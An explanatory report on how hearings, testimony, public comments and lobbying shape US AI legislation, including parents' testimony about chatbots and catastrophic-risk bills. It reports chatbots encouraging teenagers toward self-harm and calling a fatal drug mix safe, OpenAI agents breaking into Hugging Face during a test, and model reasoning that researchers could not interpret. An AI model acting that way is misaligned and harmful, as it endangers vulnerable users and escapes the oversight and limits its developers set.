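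Ohm told senators that current law offers some remedies. Victims can sue under state negligence and product liability law, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Criminal hacking laws fit less well because prosecutors usually have to prove intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human beings in mind. He asked Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a developer has to pay even if nobody can show that it was careless.

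Hawley also wanted developers to pay for damage. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Andy Kim, worried that many incidents never become public and said that voluntary promises were not enough. Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models, and he dismissed the White House commitments because a company could stop being "morally bound". Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about incident reporting. Two other Republicans, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, stressed competition with China. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate without control.

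Gallego then asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways that people cannot interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months," because researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in a form they did not fully understand. An OpenAI witness could have confirmed or disputed this at the hearing, which ended without agreement on what to do next.

### New York's subpoena threat

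Five days later the New York City Council questioned OpenAI under oath. The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, had written to five companies between September 15 and 17, asking them to testify about AI safety. Meta agreed. Google and Anthropic had declined by the September 25 deadline, and Menin authorized subpoenas for every company except Meta. Stan (2026) reports in *'These firms owe it to the public': NYC Council subpoenas SpaceXAI* that OpenAI and Google accepted on Sunday, September 27, and Anthropic late that night, hours before its subpoena was due. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not answer, and Menin subpoenaed it on Monday.

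The Council had seldom used this power. A month earlier, City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) reported that Menin had issued none in her eight months as speaker. Threatening a subpoena takes more work in the Senate, where chairs can seldom issue one alone. Some Democrats on Hawley's panel shared his anger at the companies, so he might have got their agreement if he had started earlier.

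All 51 New York City Council members could take part in the October 5 hearing, which lasted nearly ten hours. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic sent senior staff rather than their chief executives. According to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026), the first three each chose someone who works on policy, while Anthropic chose Logan Graham, who runs the team that probes its models for dangerous abilities. Four city officials, including the heads of consumer protection and cyber defense, were also due to attend. Several former employees of AI companies spoke. Coxon told the Council that on the current path humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction.

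In the exchange that drew the most attention, Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The size of the risk does matter to a legislator deciding how burdensome a rule is worth passing. But Dwyer also said that companies should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. That standard may be more useful to the Council than a percentage, since members can ask to see the case for OpenAI's next model.

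SpaceXAI stayed away that day despite its subpoena. Menin threatened to ask a state judge to enforce it, and on October 16 the company's director of global government affairs, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, testified by video. EFE's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX* reports that she would not discuss the firing of Devin Kim, one of the first employees of the AI business. Kim had told the committee that the company considered tasteful nude images acceptable. Menin called the company's account hardly credible and said its chatbot, Grok, had made sexualized images with her face in seconds. A subpoena can get a company to testify, but here the committee learned more from Kim and from Menin's own test than from the company's witness.

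The public witness list would not show that, of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, only Meta had agreed to testify without being threatened. Anthropic's initial refusal is also awkward because the company told the Council it welcomed "smart regulation".

### Written comments

Congress leaves many details of its laws to federal agencies, which must usually consider public comments before issuing a rule. A company that fails to persuade legislators can therefore try again with the agency. Some scholars fear that regulated companies win at this stage through "information capture", submitting so much technical material that officials come to depend on the companies.

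Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this idea. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets, the public files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. All the dockets concerned AI and had led to some government response. After the researchers removed short comments, duplicates and other unsuitable files, 2,664 comments remained, 709 of them from businesses. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in each comment and checked the results against documents they had marked by hand. Then they estimated how many sources each type of commenter would cite in a comment of the same typical length.

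| Type of commenter | Estimated sources cited |
|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 |
| Civil society organizations | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited laws and government documents more often than the companies they typically represent, perhaps because they leave the informal arguments to their members. These results count against the idea that industry controls the evidence through comments alone. Tran and colleagues point out that the results are also awkward for companies that ask for evidence-based policy.

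Companies did not cite their own work unusually often. Just 38 organizations accounted for 55% of self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society groups, compared with 10 businesses. However, preprints made up 64% of the research that businesses cited from their own staff, compared with 39% for universities.

Tran and colleagues interpret the differences using two terms from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An "issue advocate" uses evidence to narrow the choice to a favored policy, while an "honest broker" tries to widen the range of options that officials consider. Tran and colleagues class businesses as issue advocates because businesses cite little and rely on their own standing. They class civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of sources.

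The second label does not follow from the data. A group campaigning for a ban on face recognition could cite court rulings, research papers and news stories, all to support the ban. Tran and colleagues did not record which policies a comment favored or why it cited a source, and they say their measures are only indicators of these roles. Citation counts also leave out a company's unpublished knowledge. One paragraph about how often a model evades its safeguards might matter more to an agency than nine references.

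The study does not measure influence. Earlier research it reviews found that businesses affect final rules more than other commenters do, which would mean that businesses succeed with less documentation. Another study it cites, of 854 federal rules, found that the binding text did not change in about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. The sample also gives little information about ordinary people, because the researchers removed 10,452 short comments, about 8,300 of which came from individuals.

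### Lobbying

Federal law does not count committee testimony or comments on the public record as lobbying contacts. Lobbying reports therefore cover much of what witness lists and dockets leave out. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic's total rose from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2025 each reported about $3 million. Meta reported about $26 million that year, but its total also covers children's safety, privacy and other issues, so the gap between Meta and the newer companies is weak evidence of who lobbies hardest on AI.

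Safety and civil rights groups face a limit on lobbying that companies do not. A charity that uses the tax code's standard spending test may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, however large its budget. Groups that want to spend more set up a sister organization whose donors get no tax deduction. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement, both have this structure. Counting only the charity's lobbying would understate what either group spends.

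The reports are also vague. Each quarter, an organization reports its lobbyists, the bills and subjects they worked on, and whether they contacted the House, the Senate or an agency. It does not have to name the legislators or divide its spending by subject. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying does not count as a lobbyist, so a chief executive who dines with a few senators would not normally have to register. OpenAI's dozens of meetings would therefore appear in its report for that quarter, if at all, as part of one spending total. The report would not show which members the company met or whether it asked them for stricter or weaker rules.

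### Written evidence in Britain

UK select committees, which examine government policy and public issues, offer outsiders a more visible route. Outsiders can answer a committee's call for evidence, and the committee normally publishes the submissions it accepts on its website, next to the transcripts of its hearings. It can reject off-topic submissions and keep sensitive evidence confidential. The House of Lords committee that graded AI risks in 2024 questioned 41 expert witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written evidence.

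Outsiders who want a statement in the record of a congressional hearing usually need the committee or one of its members to add it. Representative Nancy Mace, for example, submitted the statements from two security companies, Cyera and Flashpoint, that appear in the published record of a recent U.S. House hearing.

Members may not have read every submission that their committee publishes. But the published submissions let researchers compare the people who wrote to the Lords committee with the 41 it questioned, and see whether it favored companies over unions or computer scientists over lawyers. Researchers cannot do this for a congressional hearing, because Congress does not publish a list of the people who wanted to testify.

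## People harmed by AI as witnesses

For most people harmed by an AI system, testifying is the most direct access to Congress they will ever have. They are often called "affected people" to distinguish them from those who study, sell or campaign about AI systems, though the term is harder to apply than it looks.

### Who counts as an affected person

Robert Williams fits the definition exactly. Detroit police arrested him because software had matched his face to a thief's, and he spent nearly 30 hours in custody. A bereaved parent fits it less well, because the child who talked to the chatbot is dead. The parent can describe the loss firsthand, but has to reconstruct the child's side from saved messages.

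Some parents who testify also become campaigners. Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and by that September Raine had cofounded a foundation in Adam's name. Witnesses like him describe what happened to their families and argue for what should happen next.

A news publisher may have lost income when a developer trained a model on its articles without paying, but a court could decide that the developer was entitled to use them. A publisher with a real grievance may also have a commercial interest, because it can license its articles to AI developers. Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine company Condé Nast, told a Senate subcommittee in January 2024 that AI developers had built their products with stolen goods. Seven months later, Condé Nast licensed its articles to OpenAI.

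People who live beside a data center are exposed to noise and fumes from its turbines, regardless of what its models are used for. They count as affected only if the definition covers harm from building and running AI as well as harm from its decisions. The definition should cover both, because these residents suffer harm that the system's users mostly avoid. However, they can seldom show that the turbines caused a particular illness.

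A union official who has never lost a job to AI can still speak for members who have, but has no mandate from people outside the union. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Your Data, Their Profit* (2026) lists a lawyer for the United Food and Commercial Workers among the witnesses at an August hearing on companies that use AI to set individual prices. Unlike the union's members, shoppers had no say in who represented them.

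Future people cannot testify, and they have not chosen any of those who claim to speak for them. Campaigners who fear extinction and executives who promise cures both invoke them. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner to look after their interests, but living politicians appoint the commissioner.

Speaking for someone matters most when that person would have asked for something else. In 2021 Williams asked Congress to stop police from using facial recognition. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, used Williams's arrest to promote a different remedy in the Los Angeles Times' *Facial recognition technology victimizes people of color. It must be regulated* (2022). Lieu's Facial Recognition Act would have regulated police use and left states free to ban it. He wanted a bill that both civil liberties groups and police could support, and said, perhaps rightly, that it would prevent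 more arrests like Williams's. Williams could at least object in public, which neither Adam Raine, whose father speaks for him, nor future people can do.

### Five witnesses at three sessions

| Witness | Session | Who held it | What the witness asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | July 13, 2021, official | House Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Sheila Jackson Lee, a Democrat | An end to police use of facial recognition |
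| "Jane Doe", a mother from Texas | September 16, 2025, official | Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican | Safety tests and outside certification before release, and the right to sue in open court |
| Megan Garcia | Same hearing | Same | Quick action to make companies put safety and transparency before profit |
| Matthew Raine | Same hearing | Same | A guarantee from OpenAI that ChatGPT is safe, or the withdrawal of its GPT-4o model |
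| Leila Turner-Scott | September 17, 2026, unofficial | Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat in the minority | AI safety laws, and an answer about who is responsible for dangerous advice |

All five were suing over the harm they described. A lawsuit gives a family lawyers, documents and press attention, which probably helps explain why a committee noticed these five. The witnesses also had a stake in the outcome, and no court had yet tested most of their allegations.

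Williams's most useful evidence to the subcommittee was about secrecy, which a study of error rates could not have revealed. Williams (2021), in *Testimony of Robert Williams*, recalled that officers showed him a blurry photo of a Black man, and that he held it beside his face to show it wasn't him. One officer then said the computer must have got it wrong. Without that slip, Williams would not have known that software was involved, because police and prosecutors often do not think they have to disclose its use.

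He also rejected better software as the remedy for false matches, a view legislators could not have inferred from his story. He did not want his daughters' faces in a government database, or police at their door because a camera had recorded them at a protest, even if the match was accurate. Barry Friedman, a law professor on the same panel, asked for "comprehensive, nuanced regulation", according to the Policing Project's *Testimony of Barry Friedman To the U.S. House of Representatives* (2021).

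Williams's testimony was weaker when he cited research. He told members that facial recognition misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times more often than white people. A 2019 federal study did report gaps that large, but mainly for software that checks whether two photos show the same person, while the Detroit case involved a database search. Being misidentified did not make Williams an expert on how common such errors are, and the subcommittee could have asked the agency that ran the study.

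*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), the official record of the Senate Judiciary Committee's September 2025 hearing, shows that Hawley swore in the witnesses. He said he had invited the companies, and had asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta directly, but nobody came. The parents therefore testified with no company there to dispute their accounts.

Two of the three parents had lost a child. The third, Doe, had a son in a residential treatment center after chatbots on Character.AI had encouraged him to hurt himself and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. She said the company had forced the family's lawsuit into private arbitration, citing a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped its liability at $100. Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, had learned through her lawsuit that he had written messages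 in his last minutes that she had not seen. She could not read them because the company called them trade secrets.

Raine had the messages, which his family found on Adam's phone about a week after Adam died. In his *Written Testimony* (Raine, 2025), he counted 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as by Adam. OpenAI also had the conversations and, he said, had flagged Adam's messages internally without telling his parents. In his later answers to senators, *Questions for the Record* (2025), he objected to companies using fine print to conceal evidence of harm to children. The three families therefore testified about both what chatbots had written to their children and how hard it was to find out.

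These witnesses could not establish how often such harm occurs. Raine came closest when he cited an estimate by Sam Altman of OpenAI that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. Altman had multiplied the number of suicides worldwide, about 15,000 a week, by the tenth of humanity that he said used ChatGPT. This calculation does not measure whether ChatGPT contributed to any of those deaths or prevented others.

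Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology, gave better numbers. Its researchers had posed as 14-year-olds in conversations with Meta's assistant. Even when their messages obviously referred to suicide, the assistant gave appropriate help in only about one conversation in five. A company can try to reproduce a measured failure like this, and the parents' stories showed why it mattered. The panel would have been much weaker with only one of these kinds of evidence.

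Whether a chatbot caused a death is harder to establish than what its messages said. Raine told the senators that ChatGPT "ultimately took" Adam's life, but OpenAI has denied in court that it caused his death. Kang reports in *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety* that Google and Character.AI settled with Garcia and other parents on undisclosed terms. No jury will therefore decide Garcia's case.

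Turner-Scott's session had no official standing, although some coverage implied that it did. NDTV's *ChatGPT, A Deadly Drug Mix, The Death Of A Teen* reported that she "told the US Congress" about her son, and explained further down that Jayapal had organized a shadow hearing. Her son, Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died in May 2025 after taking kratom (a plant-based drug), Xanax and alcohol. Turner-Scott, who had read more than 700 of his chat logs, said that ChatGPT at first refused to discuss drugs, that a later model gave him dosages, and that hours before his death it told him kratom and Xanax were safe together. She thought the logs showed someone trying to stay safe.

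A researcher who tested one model on one day would probably have missed that change. The logs are also evidence a court can check, and the family's lawsuit is still open. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said it had discontinued the model, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Said It Was Safe*.

### One story against a statistic

Senator Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat at the 2025 hearing, said that when families testified about online dangers, "what was an issue far away came close to home". Political scientists distinguish episodic framing, which presents an issue through one person or event, from thematic framing, which presents it through trends, causes and policies. Shanto Iyengar tested both with television news in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991). Viewers who saw a report on one poor person tended to hold poor people responsible for poverty, while viewers who saw a report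 on poverty in general more often blamed society or the government. The framing made little difference to whom viewers blamed for unemployment.

A witness's story can turn attention to the victim's conduct. After Turner-Scott spoke, some people on social media asked why her son had been seeking drugs at all. Hawley seems to have expected a similar reaction in 2025, since he opened his round of questions by stressing that Doe had used every available parental control. In Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, he defended the families as "all engaged parents". This is fair to them, but a chair who worries about blame has a reason not to invite parents who set no limits, even though a chatbot can harm their children just as badly.

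Much of the research on single victims concerns charity. *Compassion Fade* describes an experiment by Kogut and Ritov, who asked people to help pay for the treatment of either one sick child or a group of eight, at the same total cost. In their work, people tended to report more distress and compassion for one identified child than for a group. Sympathy also varied with the victim's age in *Stimulating Influenza Vaccination via Prosocial Motives*, which gave 2,968 people one of three messages about flu. Average sympathy was 6.05 for a young victim, 5.56 for an old one and 5.32 when the message gave only general information.

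Sympathy does not reliably lead to action. In the flu study, reading about a named victim had less than half as much effect on willingness to donate as on sympathy. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no advantage for one victim over many in donations, volunteering or support for policies. One experiment in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* resembles a hearing. Some participants read a description of a hospital's work, and others read a letter from parents to their child, who had died of cancer. Those who read the letter felt more emotion but were willing to give less.

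These results about donors may not apply to legislators, who also hear from party leaders, lobbyists and voters. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a moving witness necessarily wins support for a bill.

Some risks have no victims yet. As a substitute, *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested stories in which a distant risk reaches the participant personally. Participants answered questions about their own circumstances, and an AI system used the answers to write the start of the story. They then continued it themselves while the system suggested phrases, which took about six minutes in the first experiment.

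That experiment had 1,007 participants. One group used the system to write about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to the grants that train doctors. Another read a story about a girl whose cancer a new treatment had cured, and a third used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, used the same design for a cyberattack on satellites, and its reading group read a scenario from a NATO workshop. The table gives the effect of the personalized story in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. An effect of 0.36 would put the average participant in the personalized-story group above about 64% of the comparison group.

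| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Reading a text on the topic | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Writing about something else | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Reading a text on the topic | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Writing about something else | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but changed policy opinions much more on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this difference, because satellite security divides people less than science funding does. They also increased the number of policy questions from two to seven between experiments, so some of the difference may come from how opinions were measured. On science funding, the effect on policy opinions came almost entirely from people who knew little about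 the subject.

If the results carry over to AI, a legislator who has never thought about loss of control might be easier to move than one who has. But neither experiment concerned AI's risks, and feeling close to a danger is not evidence of how likely it is. One of the example scenarios Ashkinaze and colleagues published for the system is a world where gravity stops working. A bereaved parent's account has an advantage over any simulation because it describes something that happened.

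### How members choose victims

A single documented case can refute the claim that a harm never happens, which is a good reason to invite the person who suffered it. The same case can support several remedies, and the member who invites the witness usually has one in mind. At the 2025 hearing, Durbin announced a bill to let people sue AI companies in federal court, and Hawley later championed a ban on companion chatbots for minors. Doe's complaint about arbitration fits Durbin's bill better than Hawley's ban. Two days after the hearing, the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) cited the testimony of "several parents who lost their children to suicide", which describes Garcia and Raine but not Doe.

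The fit was looser at Jayapal's event, which was about surveillance and monopoly. News India Times lists Turner-Scott's fellow witnesses as a former Meta researcher, a director of the AI Now Institute and a cofounder of a climate group for Amazon employees. Jayapal said she would soon propose a federal charter for AI companies, like the one for banks. A charter might have prevented Sam Nelson's death, but so might a rule on medical advice or a larger threat of damages, and his mother's testimony cannot show which would work best. Jayapal also praised communities fighting data centers, but none of the four witnesses appeared as a resident of such a community.

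Both parties show the same habit in immigration hearings. In June 2026, a House subcommittee's Republican majority invited two bereaved parents to a hearing called "Sanctuary Policies: Victims' Perspectives", according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Sanctuary Policies* (2026). Jayapal, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, offered the parents her condolences. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Jayapal's Opening Statement* (2026) described the hearing as being about an attempt to coerce states into mass deportation. In September 2025, she had held her own shadow hearing on what deportation does to families, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Hosts Shadow Hearing on Trump's Assault on Families and Communities* (2025). The families at both hearings had suffered, but they could not tell Congress how the policies affect crime rates.

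Who gets chosen to testify also depends on how organized people are. Kang describes a video call where Garcia met parents who blamed social media for their children's deaths. These parents had lobbied for years, and the two groups now lobby legislators together. People rejected by the same hiring software have no such network because they rarely find out what they have in common.

### Harms that leave nobody to testify

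Williams found out about the software by accident, and others in his position may never find out. Individual pricing is even harder to notice. In *Groundwork's President & CEO Puts AI Surveillance Pricing on Trial*, the head of the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative says that Target's app raises a price when it detects that the customer is in the store. A shopper who overpays by a dollar does not know it, and would not travel to Washington to testify about it. The total across all shoppers could still be very large, but a committee can learn that only from someone with the sales data.

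Some people know they have lost something but cannot prove why. A translator with less work may not be able to tell whether the cause is AI, the economy or a client who moved away. Harm with one visible cause, such as harm documented in a chat log, makes for much more compelling testimony, even if translators together have lost more income than any one family could claim.

Some victims would suffer again by testifying. If a woman testified that strangers had put her face into pornography, more people might look for the images. At the 2025 hearing, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein raised this harm on behalf of its victims, and no one on the panel spoke from experience of it. Doe's pseudonym shows that committees can protect a witness's name, but a witness testifying about such images may need more protection.

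Nobody has died in an AI-aided pandemic, so insiders and researchers have to describe the danger. Loss of control is somewhat different, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, making that company an affected party. None of the five witnesses at the Senate's September hearing on rogue AI came from Hugging Face. Its engineers could have told senators how they discovered the intrusion, how it affected them, and what they still did not know when they announced it.

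People whom a new rule would hurt do not testify either. Nobody at the 2025 hearing described a chatbot that had persuaded a teenager to get help. Such teenagers may exist, and a ban might leave them worse off, but a committee would have to seek them out.

Fictional stories about AI could help committee staff decide what kinds of victims to look for. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked people to think of ways that health products might cause harm. Among those who had read no stories, 79.1% of the answers concerned privacy and well-being. Those who first read short AI-written stories about the products spread their answers more evenly over 17 types of harm. The stories are not evidence that any of these harms has happened, so staff would still need to find out whether such victims exist.

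## Whether testimony and public debate change what is legislated

The break-in at Hugging Face had already led to a bill before the Senate's September 2026 hearing on rogue AI, where nobody from the company testified. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a way of shutting them down. Lieu's office cited the breach as evidence that the danger was "no longer theoretical".

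Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a gap in the bill, which covers only systems that a developer offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill would probably not cover the Hugging Face breach, the sponsors' main example, because the breach began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

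Testimony and public debate can influence legislation by getting a topic onto the agenda, shaping a bill's text, or getting the bill enacted. The breach helped put the kill switch on the agenda, but it seems to have had less effect on the bill's text, and Congress has not enacted the bill. Conversely, a witness may supply a good clause for a bill that dies in committee.

### When a witness and a bill agree

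At the hearing on rogue AI, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended that evaluators work inside AI companies while models are in development and internal use. The law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability. About two months later, three House members released a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. The timing and the similarities alone do not establish that the witnesses influenced the draft.

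The testimony may have influenced the bill, but the breach could have led the witnesses and the drafters to the same ideas independently. The ideas were also circulating before the hearing. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed compulsory testing of advanced models by the Energy Department, including tests for loss of control, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Witnesses meet legislators' staff in private too, so a recommendation may reach a bill through those meetings rather than the hearing. And a chair who already favors a policy can invite witnesses who will recommend it.

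Dates can rule out some claims of influence. On September 29, the day before his hearing, Hawley announced his plan to make AI companies liable for reckless design, so the testimony cannot have prompted it. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on July 21 Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing advanced models. OpenAI admitted its part in the breach the same day, so Warner's staff must have drafted most of the bill without knowing about it.

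A change between drafts is better evidence that testimony had an effect. Hawley's plan would require proof that a company was reckless, whereas Ohm's proposal would sometimes not require victims to prove fault. If Hawley's bill left out the recklessness test after he heard Ohm testify, that would suggest that the testimony influenced it.

Sponsors sometimes say what influenced them. Rep. Whitesides's office describes a bill on tracking self-improving AI systems as a direct response to the July letter from AI company employees, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures. Rep. Lori Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated her to back a national bill, according to LawAI. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Peters credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving that bill's text. These statements are useful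 but probably incomplete, because politicians would rather thank researchers than lobbyists.

### What studies of hearings have found

Political scientists and sociologists have tried to measure the effect of advocacy across many issues at once. The sociologist Paul Burstein looked for an especially strong link between advocacy and policy change in Congress and found "virtually no impact". In *Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation* (2014), a chapter of his book on Congress, he suggests this might be because he had measured advocacy reported in print. Testimony might matter more, because legislators ask for it and can question the witness.

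He and Elizabeth Hirsh had tested that idea in 2007 by coding what witnesses said at hearings on 27 policy proposals and checking whether Congress enacted each one. Congress was more likely to enact a proposal when its supporters offered information that it would work. This is some of the best evidence that the content of testimony matters, but the sample is small, and a well-designed proposal may both attract such information and be easier to pass.

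The wider research is inconclusive. *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy* (Burstein, 2019) examined every test of theories about advocacy that 25 leading journals had published since 2000. The theories' predictions matched the data just over half the time. *Informational Lobbying* (Matt Lerner, 2020) summarizes an earlier review by Burstein and April Linton, which covered 53 articles that reported 230 effects. About half of the effects were statistically significant and about a fifth were large enough to matter. Lerner also points out that influence runs both ways, because groups choose whom to lobby partly based on which politicians already agree with them.

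Lerner's review cites a study by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, which followed a random sample of issues for several years and concluded that "defenders of the status quo usually get what they want". An AI company that wants no new law therefore starts with an advantage. But the review also reports that lobbying seems to work best on issues that voters ignore, and voters have been paying attention to AI since the summer of 2026.

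Legislators say that testimony matters but seldom changes their votes. Moreland-Russell, Barbero and colleagues interviewed 862 state legislators by telephone in 2012 for *Hearing from all sides* (2015). About 12% called testimony very influential, 51% somewhat influential, and 18% influential under certain conditions, such as when they had not yet made up their minds. Only 2% said that it did not influence them, and the rest gave unclear answers.

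Only 6% of legislators said that testimony changes their vote. The true share may be higher, because the question was open-ended ("How does this influence your decisions about policy?") and the figure counts only those who brought up voting unprompted. The most common effect was greater awareness of an issue. Others said they looked for more research or amended a bill. Asked what makes testimony influential, legislators mentioned the speaker's expertise and credibility most often, and personal stories much less. But people may not know what persuades them, and legislators may prefer to credit an expert rather than a crying parent.

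Researchers can compare a bill's wording with hearing transcripts instead of asking participants whether testimony mattered. Joshua Lerner's *Using Ideas As My Maps* (2017) compares testimony from 61 hearings around the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled financial regulation, with five versions of the bill. Lerner looked for sequences of at least five words that appeared in both, then removed stock phrases and agency names. In his example, a speaker proposed rating bonds with three digits, each showing the chance of default under a different level of market stress. The bill later called for a study and offered the same three digits as a model.

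The match is convincing, but the speaker, Bill Foster, was a physicist serving in Congress, not an outside witness. House members and senators gave about 4,800 of the roughly 12,000 speeches in Lerner's data, so anyone using the method to study outside witnesses has to separate out the legislators' speeches. The method also misses ideas that staff rewrite in legal language, and it cannot show whether a witness and a drafter both copied from a third document.

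In *Information and Congressional Hearings*, Diermeier and Feddersen use a mathematical model to show that hearings can inform the rest of the chamber even if committee members do not seem persuaded. *Federal Policy Activity and the Mobilization of State Lobbying Organizations* reports that congressional hearings on a subject also lead more groups to lobby on it in the states. A Senate hearing on chatbots may therefore help produce a law in California even if Congress passes nothing.

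Different tactics may suit different stages of legislating. *Learning about legislative learning*, a LegBranch piece on the environmental movement, distinguishes protest, which raises an issue's priority, from testimony, which helps legislators choose a policy. For AI, Jacob Coxon's resignation post served the same purpose as a protest, while Hobbhahn and Ohm offered the kind of detail that could help write a bill.

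### Children and chatbots

Legislators have treated harm to children as an established risk more readily than any other risk on the list. President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, but his adviser David Sacks said the administration would leave state child-safety laws alone (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bereaved parents were among those who spoke for these laws, and few politicians wanted to dispute their accounts.

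California passed one of the first such laws, SB 243. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might be misled. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, remind users they know to be minors to take breaks, and prevent the chatbot from showing those users sexual images. People harmed by a violation can sue.

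Three parents testified at a U.S. Senate hearing on September 16, 2025, less than a month before Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243. Their testimony could have affected his decision to sign, but not the legislative agenda or the bill's text, because the bill's author had introduced it in January and the legislature had passed it several days before the hearing. Megan Garcia, one of the parents, had more opportunity to influence the bill in California, where she campaigned for it after her son's death.

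On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. He said it might amount to a total ban on minors' use of such products. Both bills concerned the same children and drew on the same evidence, so differences in victims or evidence cannot explain why only one became law.

Congress has also acted against one harm that often affects children. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of real people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Teenagers whose classmates had made such images of them campaigned for it. The law was easier for the industry to accept because it regulates what people do with AI rather than how companies build it.

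Federal bills on chatbots have moved more slowly. In December 2025 a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, including some on chatbots. In June 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which would require built-in safeguards and parental settings (Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026). Schiff referred to "tragic stories of kids" in a statement published by Curtis's office (2026). The stories appear to have kept the subject on the agenda, though they do not show which safeguards would work.

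### Catastrophic risk

Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to assess the models' dangers, put safeguards in place and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Opponents, including members of Congress, had called that kind of harm speculative. Newsom did not rely on that argument, and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public.

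He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, not on whether they were used in risky settings. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous and that the law could give people a false sense of security. It is hard to know whether this was his real reason, because the AI industry had lobbied heavily against the bill and a governor has reason to give a technical objection instead of a political one. But if he meant what he wrote, more proof of the danger would not have changed his mind.

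The legislature then put three recommendations of Bommasani and colleagues, on safety information, whistleblowers and incident reporting, into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. This is stronger evidence that experts influenced a bill's text than most hearings provide, because Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, amended SB 53 after the report came out. Newsom, who could veto the bill, had also asked for the report.

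SB 53 was much less burdensome for companies than SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not let the state stop a release. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and OpenAI and Meta opposed it less strongly than they had opposed SB 1047.

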